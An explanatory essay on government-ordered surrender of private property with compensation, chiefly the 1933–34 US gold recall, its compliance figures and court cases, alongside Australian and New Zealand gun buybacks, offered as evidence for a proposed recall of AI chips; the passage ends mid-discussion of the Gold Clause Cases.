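# Compulsory surrender of private property with compensation: from the 1933 US gold recall to AI chips

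## Compulsory surrender, buybacks and how compliance is measured

Compulsory surrender is a legal duty to hand over, destroy or disable property that a person already owns lawfully, with a penalty for anyone who keeps it. Governments have imposed it on gold, firearms, tires and farmed mink, and in most of those cases they paid the owners. The best-known example is Executive Order 6102, which President Franklin Roosevelt used to recall privately held gold in the United States in 1933. Since then, governments have ordered the surrender of firearms more often than any other kind of property. A newer proposal is to retire privately owned AI chips, the processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Earlier surrenders offer evidence of what might happen if a government did this.

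The researchers who want this option worry that AI may become too dangerous to keep developing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could restrain AI development only if they can still find the existing chips and gather them into monitored data centers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let owners keep their chips under inspection, but they acknowledge that if countries decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. David Krueger's essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes getting rid of advanced chips and the factories that build them.

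### Surrender, buyback, ban, forfeiture, requisition

A buyback is a government payment for surrendered goods. People use the word for both voluntary and compulsory schemes, which confuses comparisons between them.

Owners can ignore a voluntary gun buyback and lawfully keep their guns. American cities have run many such programs, typically for a few weeks at a time and with anonymity for sellers. *Australia* (Reuter and Mouzos 2003), a study of that country's 1996–97 firearm surrender, calculates that $100,000 at $50 a gun would buy 2,000 guns, roughly 1 percent of those in an American city of 250,000 people. One program in the Pittsburgh area collected 7,184 guns in eight years. Australia banned certain rifles and shotguns before paying for them, and collected more than 640,000 between 1996 and 1997. The ban doesn't explain all of the difference, since Australia also paid far more (about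 US$359 a gun on average) and had a national budget for the program. Still, the ban gave owners a reason to comply that a voluntary buyback lacks, because keeping the guns became an offence.

New Zealand's 2019 scheme had the same structure. According to the *Auditor-General's overview*, Parliament prohibited certain firearms, magazines and parts, and owners could then hand them in to the police for compensation. The scheme included an amnesty, a period in which owners may still hold or hand in banned goods without prosecution.

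An unpaid ban imposes the same duty to surrender property under threat of punishment, but the owner bears the loss. Governments usually defend such bans under the police power, their authority to restrict or prohibit harmful things for public safety. Paid and unpaid surrender can happen at the same time. During the Australian buyback, owners could also hand in unlicensed guns of types that remained legal, but they received immunity for these, not money. A later four-month amnesty in New South Wales, also unpaid, let owners keep guns if they registered them. Owners registered 72,000 guns and handed in 5,772.

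Like compulsory surrender, forfeiture for crime transfers property to the government, but it requires an offense, either the owner's own or one in which the property played a part. In a compulsory surrender, owners have done nothing wrong unless they keep the property past the deadline.

Wartime requisition has a different purpose from a recall. An army requisitions trucks because it needs them, and once it has enough, it doesn't matter how many remain in private hands. A government that recalls a banned good wants private owners to keep very few or none. The share surrendered therefore matters much more in the cases below than it would in a requisition.

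### What a taking is

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. This appropriation is called a taking, and the power to do it without the owner's consent is called eminent domain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) explains that the power can apply to movable goods as well as land, although most of the leading cases concern land.

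A taking can come about in two ways. The government may go to court to acquire the property, in which case it more or less admits that it owes compensation, and the dispute is over the amount or whether the purpose is a public one. Or the government may act without going to court, and an owner sues, claiming that the action was a taking. The government may then deny that it owes anything.

The simplest kind of taking is physical, where officials remove or occupy the property. In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property, but a rule restricts it so severely that the government must still pay compensation. Ordering owners to deliver chips to a government depot resembles a physical taking. If they must instead keep the chips switched off in their own buildings, the question is whether the order is a regulatory taking, which is harder for owners to prove and for governments to budget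 for.

Just compensation is the payment the Fifth Amendment requires, normally fair market value at the time of the taking. It doesn't depend on what the owner paid or on sentimental attachment. The date of the taking matters a good deal for property whose price changes quickly.

### The compliance rate and its denominator

The obvious measure of a surrender is its compliance rate, which is the number of items that owners surrendered or otherwise lawfully disposed of, divided by the number the order covered (the eligible stock). Officials can usually count the numerator well because they received, paid for and crushed the goods, but the eligible stock is harder to count.

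Under a hypothetical surrender order, owners hand in 100,000 items. If the eligible stock was 120,000, the compliance rate is 83 percent and 20,000 items remain in private hands, so the order succeeded apart from some stragglers. If the stock was 250,000, the rate is 40 percent and 150,000 items remain, which is closer to mass refusal. The depots, receipts and cost to the treasury are the same in both cases.

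Compliance is also hard to measure in real cases. Reuter and Mouzos report two totals for guns collected in Australia, 643,726 and 659,940, which differ by less than 3 percent. Estimates of the share of banned guns collected range from 40 percent to 80 percent, which implies that between about 800,000 and 1.6 million guns were eligible.

By February 2020, New Zealand police had collected or modified 61,332 guns. Police estimates of the number of newly prohibited guns in the country ranged from 54,910 to 240,000, so the compliance rate was somewhere between 26 and 112 percent. A rate above 100 percent means that the lowest estimate was too low or that the count included guns the estimate did not cover. Because of this uncertainty, the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* reached no conclusion on compliance.

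In one set of estimates, the police multiplied a figure for all the rifles in the country, 758,811, by the share they assumed the new law prohibited. A share of 5 percent gives 37,941 rifles, and 20 percent gives 151,762. Almost the whole spread comes from that assumed share, and the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, which the police hired to review the numbers, had low confidence in it.

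### Registers, import records and surveys

A register is the best source for the denominator of a compliance rate, but it can be incomplete or inaccurate. New Zealand had records only of its military-style semi-automatics, which owners needed a special license endorsement to hold. The Office of the Auditor-General reported that owners had handed in 10,009 of these 15,037 guns, or 67 percent. The police could account for 95 percent when they included guns still going through dealer claims, valuation or applications to keep them. But the recorded total had varied from 13,175 to 15,037 because of poor record-keeping in earlier years.

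Registers also omit whatever owners never registered, which can inflate the compliance rate. The Australian state of Victoria had 220,000 registered guns in the banned categories and took in about 210,000 guns, a fifth of which had never been registered. The rate is 95 percent if all the surrendered guns are counted, but about 70 percent for registered guns alone, according to Reuter and Mouzos (their rounded figures give nearer 76). The rate for unregistered guns can't be calculated because nobody knows how many there were.

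Import records are suitable for estimating ownership in a country that makes few of the goods itself. Australia imported 567,070 firearms from 1988 to 1997. That is under a fifth of the roughly 3.2 million guns that Australians probably owned before the buyback, so an estimate based on imports has to include decades of earlier records and guess how many old guns no longer existed. Customs categories are also a problem, because the Australian figures separate rifles from shotguns, whereas the ban depended on whether a gun was self-loading. New Zealand's reviewers found the same mismatch and added that changing a gun's parts could make a legal gun prohibited or a prohibited gun legal.

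Surveys can count goods that officials never recorded, provided that people answer honestly. The 3.2 million figure for Australia comes from a poll taken after the buyback, which suggested that about 2.5 million guns remained, plus the guns already collected. On that basis the buyback removed about 20 percent of all Australian guns. Because most Australian guns were never banned, this percentage can't measure compliance, although writers sometimes cite it as if it did. When the pollsters asked about illegal guns directly, three-quarters of those who had owned one said they no longer did. Reuter and Mouzos reasonably regard such answers as particularly suspect at a time of loud public disapproval. Other estimates of the total Australian stock had less evidence behind them and went as high as 11 million, with no known origin.

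### Goods that leave the count

Suppose the hypothetical stock of 120,000 items comes from a register. Before the order took effect, owners had exported 10,000 of them and lost or scrapped another 4,000 without telling anyone, and the order exempts 6,000 more. The eligible stock is then 100,000, so what looked like 83 percent compliance was complete.

How an export is counted depends on when the item left the country and whether it left lawfully. An item exported before the order was never part of the eligible stock. An item lawfully exported afterward to escape the ban belongs in the numerator as a lawful disposal. An item smuggled out does not count as compliance, because the owner broke the order, even though fewer banned items remain in the country. Official statistics are seldom detailed enough to separate these cases.

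Exemptions and alterations also make compliance harder to measure. New Zealand let pest controllers, collectors and some others apply to keep prohibited guns, and 1,022 of the 1,750 applications were still pending in February 2020. Until the police decided, the guns in those applications were neither surrendered nor unlawfully held. Owners could also have a gunsmith permanently alter a gun to make it legal, and the police subsidized the work. Altered guns count toward the 61,332 even though their owners kept them. Payment records would undercount the guns collected, since nearly 9 percent of those collected by late December 2019 came in under the amnesty, without payment.

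A compliance rate also doesn't show how many items are still outstanding. Ninety percent compliance leaves 1,000 items from a stock of 10,000 and a million from a stock of ten million. A government may tolerate a remainder of guns or gold in proportion to the original stock. Scher and colleagues argue that for AI chips the danger depends on the absolute number that escape monitoring, because enough of them together could train a dangerous model whatever fraction of the world's chips they represent. By that standard, a chip recall could fail even with a compliance rate that would be considered very good for guns.

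### Five questions for each case

Since the rate alone explains so little, each of the later cases needs the same five questions.

1. Was the stock known? A government with a good register can write to the owners who have not complied. Without one it has to wait for them to come forward. Chips leave sales records, and *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of them, but Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have no formal records to follow. Finding a chip is also only the step before getting its owner to give it up.

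2. What was paid, compared with what the item was worth to its owner? Australia used a single national price list, meant to reflect market value, so that owners could not shop around among the states. A price below market value gives people a reason to hold on. A generous one can draw in goods from elsewhere, and if people expect a second buyback it puts a floor under the price of anything they acquire in the meantime.

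3. What was the penalty, on paper and in practice? In New South Wales the maximum sentence for possessing a prohibited firearm was fourteen years. For possession without a license, a lesser offense with a two-year maximum, one study found 284 people convicted, of whom eleven went to prison. Most paid a fine, on average A$439. An owner weighing the odds would do well to look at the second set of numbers.

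4. Does a kept item stay useful or valuable? A gold coin can sit in a drawer for forty years and lose nothing, and a hidden gun still fires. Prohibition may even raise the price: for four of five gun models that the New South Wales police tracked, the illicit price was at least four times the legal one. An H100 draws 700 watts when it runs, and an owner who wants to do serious work with it needs many more like it, connected and cooled.

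5. How many owners were there? New Zealand's police held 605 collection events and processed more than 36,000 transactions to gather some 60,000 guns. Most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, where an inspector can simply walk in and count. The difficulty is at the small end. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult.

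## The US gold recall of 1933 and 1934

At the start of 1933, gold was still money in the United States. People could hold gold coin or gold certificates, which were paper notes that the Treasury issued against gold in its vaults and redeemed on demand. Federal Reserve notes, the ordinary banknotes, were also redeemable in gold, but the Federal Reserve banks had to keep only 40 cents of gold behind each dollar of these notes. The banks would run out of gold if too many people redeemed their notes.

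### Why the government wanted the gold

Michigan closed its banks on February 14, 1933, and depositors in other states began withdrawing cash in case their own banks closed too. The *Federal Reserve Bulletin* for April 1933 puts the demand for currency between February 15 and March 4 at $1.63 billion, including $300 million in gold coin and gold certificates. More than half of that demand came in the first three days of March.

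Withdrawals strained the gold reserve even when depositors took paper. Withdrawing $100 in gold coin removed $100 of gold, while withdrawing $100 in new Federal Reserve notes removed none but required the reserve banks to hold $40 of gold against the notes. On February 1 the twelve reserve banks had $1,476 million more in reserves than the law required. By March 4 that excess had fallen to $416 million. Another week like the one that began on February 27, when withdrawals came to about $1.2 billion, would have tied up roughly $490 million more in reserves, even if nobody had taken gold.

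Officials publicly said they were calling in the gold to stop the run. They also wanted the government to collect the gain from a devaluation, though they did not say so at first. If the government reduced the amount of gold in a dollar, each ounce would be worth more dollars, and its owner would gain the difference. On May 12, 1933, Congress authorized Roosevelt to cut the dollar's gold content by up to half. In January 1934, he told Congress that the government should own any increase in the dollar value of the country's gold.

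It is hard to say how seriously Roosevelt was already considering devaluation when he signed the recall order on April 5. The run was over by then. The reserve banks had $1,262 million more than the legal minimum, an excess nearly as large as at the beginning of February. They therefore no longer needed the remaining coin to stay solvent, but a government planning to devalue would still have wanted it.

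### The lists of March 1933

On March 6, two days after taking office, Roosevelt closed the country's banks and forbade them to pay out gold. On March 8 the Federal Reserve Board asked the reserve banks to list everyone who had recently withdrawn gold and did not return it by March 13, a deadline it soon extended to March 27. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1933) passed the request on to the banks in its district and asked for the name and address of each person who had withdrawn gold coin or certificates since February 1.

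The Dallas letter did not explain what the Board intended to do with the names. Withdrawers had reason to fear that the Board would publish their names. They also had reason to fear prosecution, since Roosevelt's March 6 proclamation invoked a statute with a maximum sentence of ten years.

Between March 4 and March 31, the public and the banks returned $260 million of gold coin and $370 million of gold certificates, about twice what had gone out during the run. The Federal Reserve Board attributed this to the new rules and to a general recognition that the gold belonged in the country's reserves. Banks had also begun to reopen on March 13, and depositors who trusted their bank again had less reason to keep gold at home. Because these causes overlapped, the totals can't show how much the lists contributed. But banks could name the people who had just withdrawn gold, while they usually could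 not identify people whose families had held it for decades.

### What Executive Order 6102 required

Treasury Secretary William Woodin justified the April order mainly as a matter of fairness. In a statement that the Federal Reserve Board (1933) telegraphed to the reserve banks, he noted that many citizens had turned in their gold voluntarily while others had not, and argued that everyone should have to do the same. He added that private hoards served no useful purpose, whereas gold in the reserve banks could support currency and credit.

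*Executive Order 6102* (Roosevelt, 1933) prohibited the hoarding of gold coin, gold bullion and gold certificates in the continental United States. It defined hoarding as withdrawing and withholding gold "from the recognized and customary channels of trade." This definition went well beyond panic withdrawals and included, for example, a family that had kept a few hundred dollars of gold coin in a drawer since before the First World War.

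Owners had until May 1, 1933, to deliver their gold to a Federal Reserve bank, one of its branches or agencies, or any member bank of the Federal Reserve System. The duty applied to individuals, partnerships and companies, and covered gold they owned on or before April 28. Anyone who acquired gold later had three days to hand it in. Member banks then had to send this gold and their own to the Federal Reserve banks. Because banks collected the gold and their tellers already knew how to count coin, the government needed no separate depots or valuers.

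For each delivery, the bank paid an equivalent amount in another form of US money. Owners received a $20 bill for a $20 gold coin and the statutory price of $20.67 per troy ounce for bullion. The Treasury would reimburse reasonable costs of transport and insurance. Owners facing extraordinary hardship could apply for more time, but they had to do so in writing and under oath, stating how much gold they had and where it was.

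The order exempted four groups of holdings:

- gold that industry, the professions and the arts needed within a reasonable time, which covered jewelers and dentists, along with reasonable working stocks at mines and refineries
- up to $100 per person in coin and certificates combined, and coins with a recognized special value to collectors
- coin and bullion in trust or earmarked for foreign governments, foreign central banks and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank that serves central banks
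- coin and bullion under license for other proper transactions, such as gold that a firm had imported in order to re-export it.

The $100 allowance amounted to about 4.8 ounces. Because it applied to each person, a couple with three children could plausibly claim $500.

Treasury regulations of April 29, reprinted in the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1933) for May, required a jeweler or dentist who wanted to buy gold to swear to how much the business normally used in 90 days, how much it had used the year before and the total it had on hand. Dealers had to record the name and address of every buyer.

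Willful violations of the order carried a fine of up to $10,000, and individuals could also go to prison for up to ten years. Company officers who knowingly took part faced the same punishment. Because a violation had to be willful, it mattered whether owners knew they had to surrender their gold. Six days before the deadline, Woodin announced that the Treasury was sending a poster with the order's full text to every post office and bank. He also explained that people could recognize a gold certificate by its title and its yellow seal and serial number. Federal Reserve notes also had wording about redemption in gold, but people did not have to turn those in.

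### Section 5(b) and the second power

Roosevelt based the order on section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, an October 1917 statute written for wartime. On March 9, 1933, Congress extended the section to "any other period of national emergency declared by the President," as quoted in Numismatic News' *Government melted recalled coins*. The amended section allowed the president to regulate or prohibit the hoarding of gold once he himself had declared an emergency, which is why the April order begins by declaring that the emergency still existed.

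The same act of March 9 gave the Treasury Secretary a separate power by adding section 11(n) to the Federal Reserve Act. He could require anyone to deliver gold to the Treasury if he judged this necessary to protect the currency. Section 11(n) set no prison term, but anyone who failed to comply owed a penalty of twice the value of the gold, even if the failure was not willful. The Treasury could sue to collect it.

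In April the administration relied only on section 5(b). It turned to section 11(n) in December, a few weeks after a judge ruled that the Treasury Secretary, not the president, should have signed the order. The ruling came in the prosecution of Frederick Campbell, a New York lawyer.

### From the August reports to the Gold Reserve Act

On April 20, before the surrender deadline, Roosevelt prohibited gold exports without a license. If people had obeyed the April 5 order, the Treasury could license them to export gold for a contract they had already signed.

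On August 28 Roosevelt replaced both April orders. The new order, distributed to banks in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Executive Order Relating to the Hoarding, Earmarking and Export of Gold* (1933), gave everyone who still held gold fifteen days to file a sworn report with the tax authorities. The report had to list the kind, amount and location of the gold, name anyone for whom the filer was holding it, and explain why the transaction requiring the gold could not be made in other currency. An owner's report also counted as an application for a license to keep the gold. After thirty days, holding gold without a license became an offense.

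The April exemptions for $100 per person and for collectors' coins remained in force, and holders of these did not have to report them. Roosevelt also preserved any liability under the April order, so people who had missed the May deadline got no amnesty and would have identified themselves to the government by filing. The reports could in principle have given the Treasury the register it lacked, but the owners it most wanted to find had good reason not to file. A further order, on August 29, dealt with newly mined gold.

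Henry Morgenthau, then acting Treasury Secretary, issued the next demand on December 28. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Order of the Secretary of the Treasury* (1933) contains its text. He required delivery "forthwith" and ended the $100 allowance for coin and certificates, keeping one only for scrap gold. Collectors could keep rare coins but at first had to give up $2.50 pieces. In January he let them keep up to four $2.50 pieces of each date, design and mint as part of a collection. The New York bank asked commercial banks to telephone or telegraph any customer they believed to be holding gold. These messages were probably more effective than the posters for people whose banks knew about their gold.

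The Federal Reserve banks also had to surrender their gold. In late November 1933 they had gold reserves of $3,573 million, more than eleven times the gold coin still outside official vaults. On December 14 government officials proposed using section 11(n) to take the reserve banks' gold. Eugene Black, the governor of the Federal Reserve Board, objected. The Board's lawyers advised that the section did not apply to the reserve banks. The Board resolved that if the Treasury demanded the gold anyway, the banks should hand it over under protest and preserve their legal rights. Black persuaded Roosevelt to ask Congress instead. Black's account appears in the February 1934 *Federal Reserve Bulletin*.

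Roosevelt sent his message to Congress on January 15, 1934, and signed the Gold Reserve Act on January 30. The act transferred title to the reserve banks' gold to the United States in return for dollar credits at the Treasury. It ended the coining of gold for domestic use and the redemption of currency in gold, and directed the Treasury to melt the coins into bars. People could hold gold only as Treasury regulations allowed. Anyone who broke those regulations would forfeit the gold and also owe a penalty of twice its value. Congress also ratified everything that Roosevelt and the Treasury had done under the act of March 9, which made it harder for an owner to argue that the earlier orders had lacked authority.

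The next afternoon Roosevelt devalued the dollar.

### How much came back

The Federal Reserve counted the gold coin and certificates held outside the Treasury and the reserve banks, so the figures for the recall's main stages are unusually good. In the table, the certificate figure for March 31 and both figures for May 10 are the March 4 totals minus the reported returns.

| Date | Coin outstanding ($ million) | Certificates outstanding ($ million) | Stage |
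|---|---|---|---|
| January 31, 1933 | 480 | 590 | Before the run |
| March 4, 1933 | 625 | 760 | Height of the run |
| March 31, 1933 | 365 | 390 | After the lists, before the April order |
| May 10, 1933 | 325 | 290 | Nine days after the deadline |
| November 29, 1933 | 311 | 217 | After the August reporting duty |
| January 1934 | 287 | not available | After the December order |

Most of the gold that people returned came back before Roosevelt issued the order. They returned $645 million of coin and certificates between March 4 and April 5, and only another $125 million by May 10. Of the $365 million in coin outstanding on March 31, people had returned about $40 million, or 11 percent, by May 10. The prospect of ten years in prison seems to have persuaded very few of the remaining holders, though those most willing to return their gold had already done so.

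The $100 allowance complicates that judgment. On May 10 about $615 million in coin and certificates was still outstanding, and all of it would have been lawful if some six million people, in a country of about 125 million, had each held $100. The December order provides a rough test because it abolished the allowance. If the allowance had been the main reason people kept their coin, a large part of the $311 million outstanding in November should have come in during the weeks after the order, but only about $24 million did.

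Either the owners of the other $287 million ignored the December order, or much of that coin was not there to surrender.

### The missing $287 million

Federal Reserve statisticians chose the second explanation. They had always known that their coin figure included some lost coins. The Federal Reserve Board's *Supplement to Banking & Monetary Statistics* (1962) explains that after January 1934 they stopped counting coin in circulation as part of the national gold stock, on the ground that the 1933 orders had retired it. They also subtracted $287 million from the figures for earlier years. The notes to *Monetary Gold Stock for United States*, a National Bureau of Economic Research data series, describe a revision of that size to the figures from 1914 onward.

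Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz rejected the revision in a footnote to *A Monetary History of the United States*, which the economist David Henderson (2010) quotes. They added up estimates of the gold that people had lost, the gold that had left the country unrecorded, and the coin that owners returned after 1934. The total was far less than half of the $287 million. They concluded that most of the missing coin was still illegally in private hands in January 1934, and they put the $287 million back into their series.

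Their view seems more likely. Subtracting $287 million from every year's figure since 1914 implies that this coin was already gone by 1914. The official count for November 1914 was about $600 million, so nearly half of the coin on record would have to have been lost or abroad before the Federal Reserve System opened. Some of it surely was, but nearly half seems like a lot, since people took care not to lose gold coin.

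The compliance rate for coin depends on this dispute and on when the count begins. Holders returned $338 million of coin between March 4, 1933, and January 1934. On the official assumption, the missing $287 million was never available to surrender, so holders returned all the eligible coin and compliance was 100 percent. If owners kept all of the missing coin, the rate was 338 out of 625, or 54 percent. Friedman and Schwartz thought owners held more than half of the missing coin, but not all of it. If owners held exactly half, about $144 million, the rate would be 70 percent, so Friedman and Schwartz's view implies a rate between 54 and 70 percent.

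That result covers the whole campaign, including the lists. The right baseline for the surrender orders alone is the $365 million outstanding at the end of March, of which $78 million came back by January. Compliance was then between 21 and 35 percent on Friedman and Schwartz's view, and still 100 percent on the official one.

These rates may overstate compliance by private owners. The count of coin outside the Treasury and the reserve banks included coin in commercial banks, which government examiners supervised and which had strong reasons to comply. Removing the banks' coin from both the numerator and the denominator would lower the rate for everyone else. Including collectors' coins, which owners could lawfully keep, has the opposite effect, but nobody knows how much of the $287 million they made up. Privately held bullion never appeared in the official gold stock, so its compliance rate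 is unknown.

Earlier figures suggest who gave up their coin. In April 1931, before the big withdrawals of the Depression began, $350 million of coin was in circulation. By March 4, 1933, people had taken out another $275 million. The $338 million that came back is enough to account for all of those withdrawals plus $63 million of the older coin. That left $287 million outstanding, not far below the 1931 level. The totals can't prove that the recently withdrawn coins were the ones that returned, but it would make sense, because banks had just handed them to people they knew, while the older coin had been out of sight for years.

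By November 29, holders had returned 71 percent of the March 4 total of gold certificates, compared with 50 percent for coin. More people probably spent their certificates, which then passed through a bank sooner or later. There was also less reason to hoard a certificate once the Treasury had stopped redeeming it, whereas a coin still contained gold.

### What the $35 price did

Before the devaluation, a dollar was 25.8 grains of gold, nine-tenths pure. The Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* for March 1934 gives the new weight as 15 5/21 grains of the same purity, about 59 percent of the old one. The old dollar therefore contained 23.22 grains of pure gold, and the new one about 13.71. Since a troy ounce is 480 grains, the price of an ounce of pure gold rose from $20.67 to $35.

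A person who handed in $1,000 of gold coin in April 1933 gave up 48.4 ounces of gold, valued at $20.67 an ounce. The bank paid $1,000 in paper money, the full legal price that day. Ten months later the same gold was worth $1,693 at the Treasury's new price, so the former owner had missed a gain of $693, or 69 percent.

The paper money had also lost some buying power. By the end of January 1934, wholesale prices were about 21 percent above their low of the previous spring, so the $1,000 bought about as much as $826 had bought then. Gold worth $1,693 would have bought about 40 percent more than $1,000 had bought that spring, if its owner could have sold it at that price.

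The gain, $2.81 billion according to the NBER notes, went to the Treasury. Most of it came from gold the Treasury and the reserve banks already had. But the 69 percent price increase also applied to the $338 million of coin that holders had returned, and to the gold behind the $543 million of certificates they had returned by late November. The increase on that gold was about $610 million, over a fifth of the total. This is roughly what the previous holders gave up by complying, though some of them were banks.

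The timing made the recall look worse to people who had obeyed promptly. The surrender deadline was May 1, and Congress authorized the devaluation eleven days later. Owners who had missed the deadline now knew their coin might double in dollar value. Between May 10 and November 29, the amount of coin outstanding fell by only $14 million, perhaps partly because of the prospect of a higher price.

After the devaluation, the Treasury tried to deny the gain to anyone who had disobeyed the earlier orders. From February 1934 the mints paid $35 an ounce, less small charges, for newly mined gold, scrap and recent imports. Sellers generally had to swear to the gold's source, and the mints refused gold held in violation of those orders. People who turned in hoarded coin late received only the old dollar amount. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Information from the Secretary of the Treasury Relative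 to Names and Addresses* (1934) told banks to record each late owner's name and address and to get a signed explanation for the delay.

Paying only face value for coin surrendered late was fair to the people who had complied on time, since paying $35 an ounce would have rewarded the holdouts. But it also gave holdouts a reason to keep their gold hidden. An owner with $1,000 of old coin could hand it in for $1,000 and in effect admit the offense in writing, or could keep metal worth $1,693 abroad.

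The penalty was heavy enough to deter owners only if they saw a real chance of being caught. Suppose this owner hoped to sell the coin eventually for $1,693. If officials found it first, the owner would forfeit it and owe twice its value, or $3,386. Leaving aside prison, the trouble of selling illegally and the years of waiting, keeping the coin paid more on average than surrendering it if the chance of getting caught was below about 14 percent, as it was for almost everyone.

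### Prosecutions and the end of the ban

Federal agents did not search homes or the nation's safe-deposit boxes for gold. A supposed Roosevelt order to seal the boxes and open them in front of a tax agent is a hoax that first appeared in a book in 1996 and still circulates. The government brought few prosecutions. After the case against Campbell failed, the best-known prosecutions relied on the later orders and the Gold Reserve Act.

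Several of the cases concerned people trading gold. Gus Farber, a San Francisco jeweler, sold thirteen $20 coins without a license to a buyer who was helping the Secret Service. In April 1939 agents arrested more than a dozen men, including Farber and his father, in simultaneous raids in San Francisco, San Jose, Oakland and New York, and seized about $24,000 of gold. If Friedman and Schwartz are right that owners were illegally keeping at least $144 million of coin in 1934, the gold seized was worth less than 0.02 percent of that amount.

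In another case from the late 1930s, David Baraban and his son lost their license to deal in scrap gold. They continued their refining business under a license in another person's name. Agents raided the premises and found a hidden box of American and foreign gold coins.

Louis Ruffino's case was closer to simple possession. He lived in Sutter Creek, in California's gold-mining country, and had 78 ounces of gold, worth $2,730 at the official price. A court sentenced him to six months in jail and a $500 fine, and the government took the gold. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1940. The sentence was far below the ten-year maximum, but still much worse for a small owner than accepting paper money in 1933.

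The largest seizure from a private safe-deposit box came out of a tax evasion case. In 1936 officials used a search warrant to take more than 10,000 ounces of gold from a box belonging to Zelik Josefowitz, who was not an American citizen. At $35 an ounce, the gold was worth over $350,000, far more than the entire Farber operation recovered. Officials could find a hoard like this when they were already investigating its owner for something else. An ordinary family with a few coins at home had little to fear unless it tried to sell them.

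The ban long outlasted the emergency that had justified it. In 1964 the government again allowed people to own gold certificates, though the Treasury would not redeem them in gold. In August 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that let Americans buy, hold and sell gold freely from December 31, more than forty-one years after the May 1933 deadline.

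## What the courts decided about the gold

Federal prosecutors brought their first indictment under the gold orders in September 1933, against Frederick Campbell, a New York lawyer who kept 27 gold bars at the Chase National Bank. He had bought them in October 1932 and January 1933, before any ban. Time's 1933 report on the indictment, *JUDICIARY*, valued the bars at $135,000 at the old gold price and $200,574 at the price that September. The first figure implies about 6,500 ounces.

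Campbell had not handed in the bars by the May deadline. On September 13 Chase warned him that it would have to report his gold under the August order and then surrender it unless he got a license. He demanded the bars back three days later. The bank refused, and he sued on September 26. Within two days a grand jury indicted him for failing to file his own report. According to *Charge of Hoarding*, a United Press Association wire story from that week, he said he didn't care if he went to jail in defense of his constitutional rights.

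In October the grand jury added a second count, for continuing to own the gold without a license. Campbell then sued the US attorney, George Medalie, to stop the prosecution. Time reported that if Campbell lost in the Supreme Court, the Justice Department would be free to pursue some 30,000 other people who had ignored the orders.

### A lawful requisition by the wrong official

John Woolsey, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, ruled on all of this on November 16 in *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank of City of New York* (1933). He dismissed both civil suits without deciding the constitutional questions. The claim against Chase was a contract dispute between a New York resident and a New York bank, so it belonged in a state court. Campbell couldn't turn it into a federal case by predicting that the bank would cite the president's orders in its defense. Woolsey dismissed the suit against Medalie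 because Campbell could make the same constitutional arguments in the criminal case.

In the criminal case, Campbell argued that bullion, unlike coin, was an ordinary commodity and that Congress's power over money did not extend to it. Woolsey disagreed, because the Treasury could coin bullion or issue certificates against it. He concluded that Congress could require reports of privately held gold, prohibit hoarding and requisition the gold. A requisition was an exercise of eminent domain, so the government had to pay just compensation. It could pay afterward, and the courts would settle any dispute over the amount.

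But the act of March 9 gave the president power only over hoarding and left it to the Treasury Secretary to demand the gold itself. Section 5 of Roosevelt's August order prohibited people from keeping any ownership interest in gold without a license. In Woolsey's view this was a requisition, which only the Secretary could order. Because the Secretary had not yet done so, Woolsey dismissed the second count.

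This affected whether owners could get paid. Woolsey relied on a Supreme Court case about a mining claim in Alaska. In July 1900 an army general named Randall occupied the claim to build a post and promised the mining company compensation. Only the Secretary of War had authority to take land for the army, and he didn't approve the occupation until December. The Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing under the Fifth Amendment for the months before he approved it, because the general could not commit the government to pay.

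Campbell faced a similar problem. He risked ten years in prison if he kept his bars, but he might have had no enforceable claim to payment if he gave them up on the president's order. Woolsey called section 5 confiscatory for this reason, even though the Treasury Secretary could have lawfully demanded the same bars on the same day. The order was void because the president had issued it instead of the Secretary, and the government's duty to pay depended on who gave the order.

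Campbell's victory was narrower than popular accounts suggest. Woolsey upheld the duty to report and ordered Campbell to stand trial for failing to do so. Campbell had objected that a report would incriminate him under the April order, Executive Order 6102, but Woolsey answered that he should have filed the form and raised the objection there. Woolsey also said in passing that the April order was invalid for the same reason as section 5, but Roosevelt had already revoked it and neither count depended on it.

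The government easily fixed the defect. Morgenthau issued the Treasury's own order on December 28, and Chase surrendered Campbell's gold on January 2, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's opinion in *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank* (1934). The earlier ruling had delayed the surrender by less than seven weeks. The appeals court agreed that the suit against Chase did not belong in federal court. In October 1934 the Supreme Court declined to hear either of Campbell's civil suits, according to *Constitutional Law* (1934), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*.

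### The three Gold Clause Cases

The Supreme Court first ruled on the gold program in February 1935, in cases about debts and paper money. Many bonds contained a gold clause, a promise to pay in gold coin of a fixed weight or its equivalent. The clause protected lenders against devaluation, but on June 5, 1933, Congress passed a joint resolution that let borrowers pay such debts dollar for dollar in any legal currency.

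In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad*, which involved railroad bonds, the Court held that Congress could override gold clauses in private contracts. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that private contracts are subject to Congress's constitutional powers, and that Congress may set aside terms that interfere with its control of the currency. The bondholders received only the face amount.

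In *Nortz v. United States* (1935), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the plaintiff had owned $106,300 in gold certificates. He presented them on January 17, 1934, the deadline for surrendering gold under the Treasury's latest order, and demanded gold coin. The Treasury gave him $106,300 in paper money that he could not redeem in gold. He alleged that gold was then worth at least $33.43 an ounce and sued for the difference, $64,334.07.

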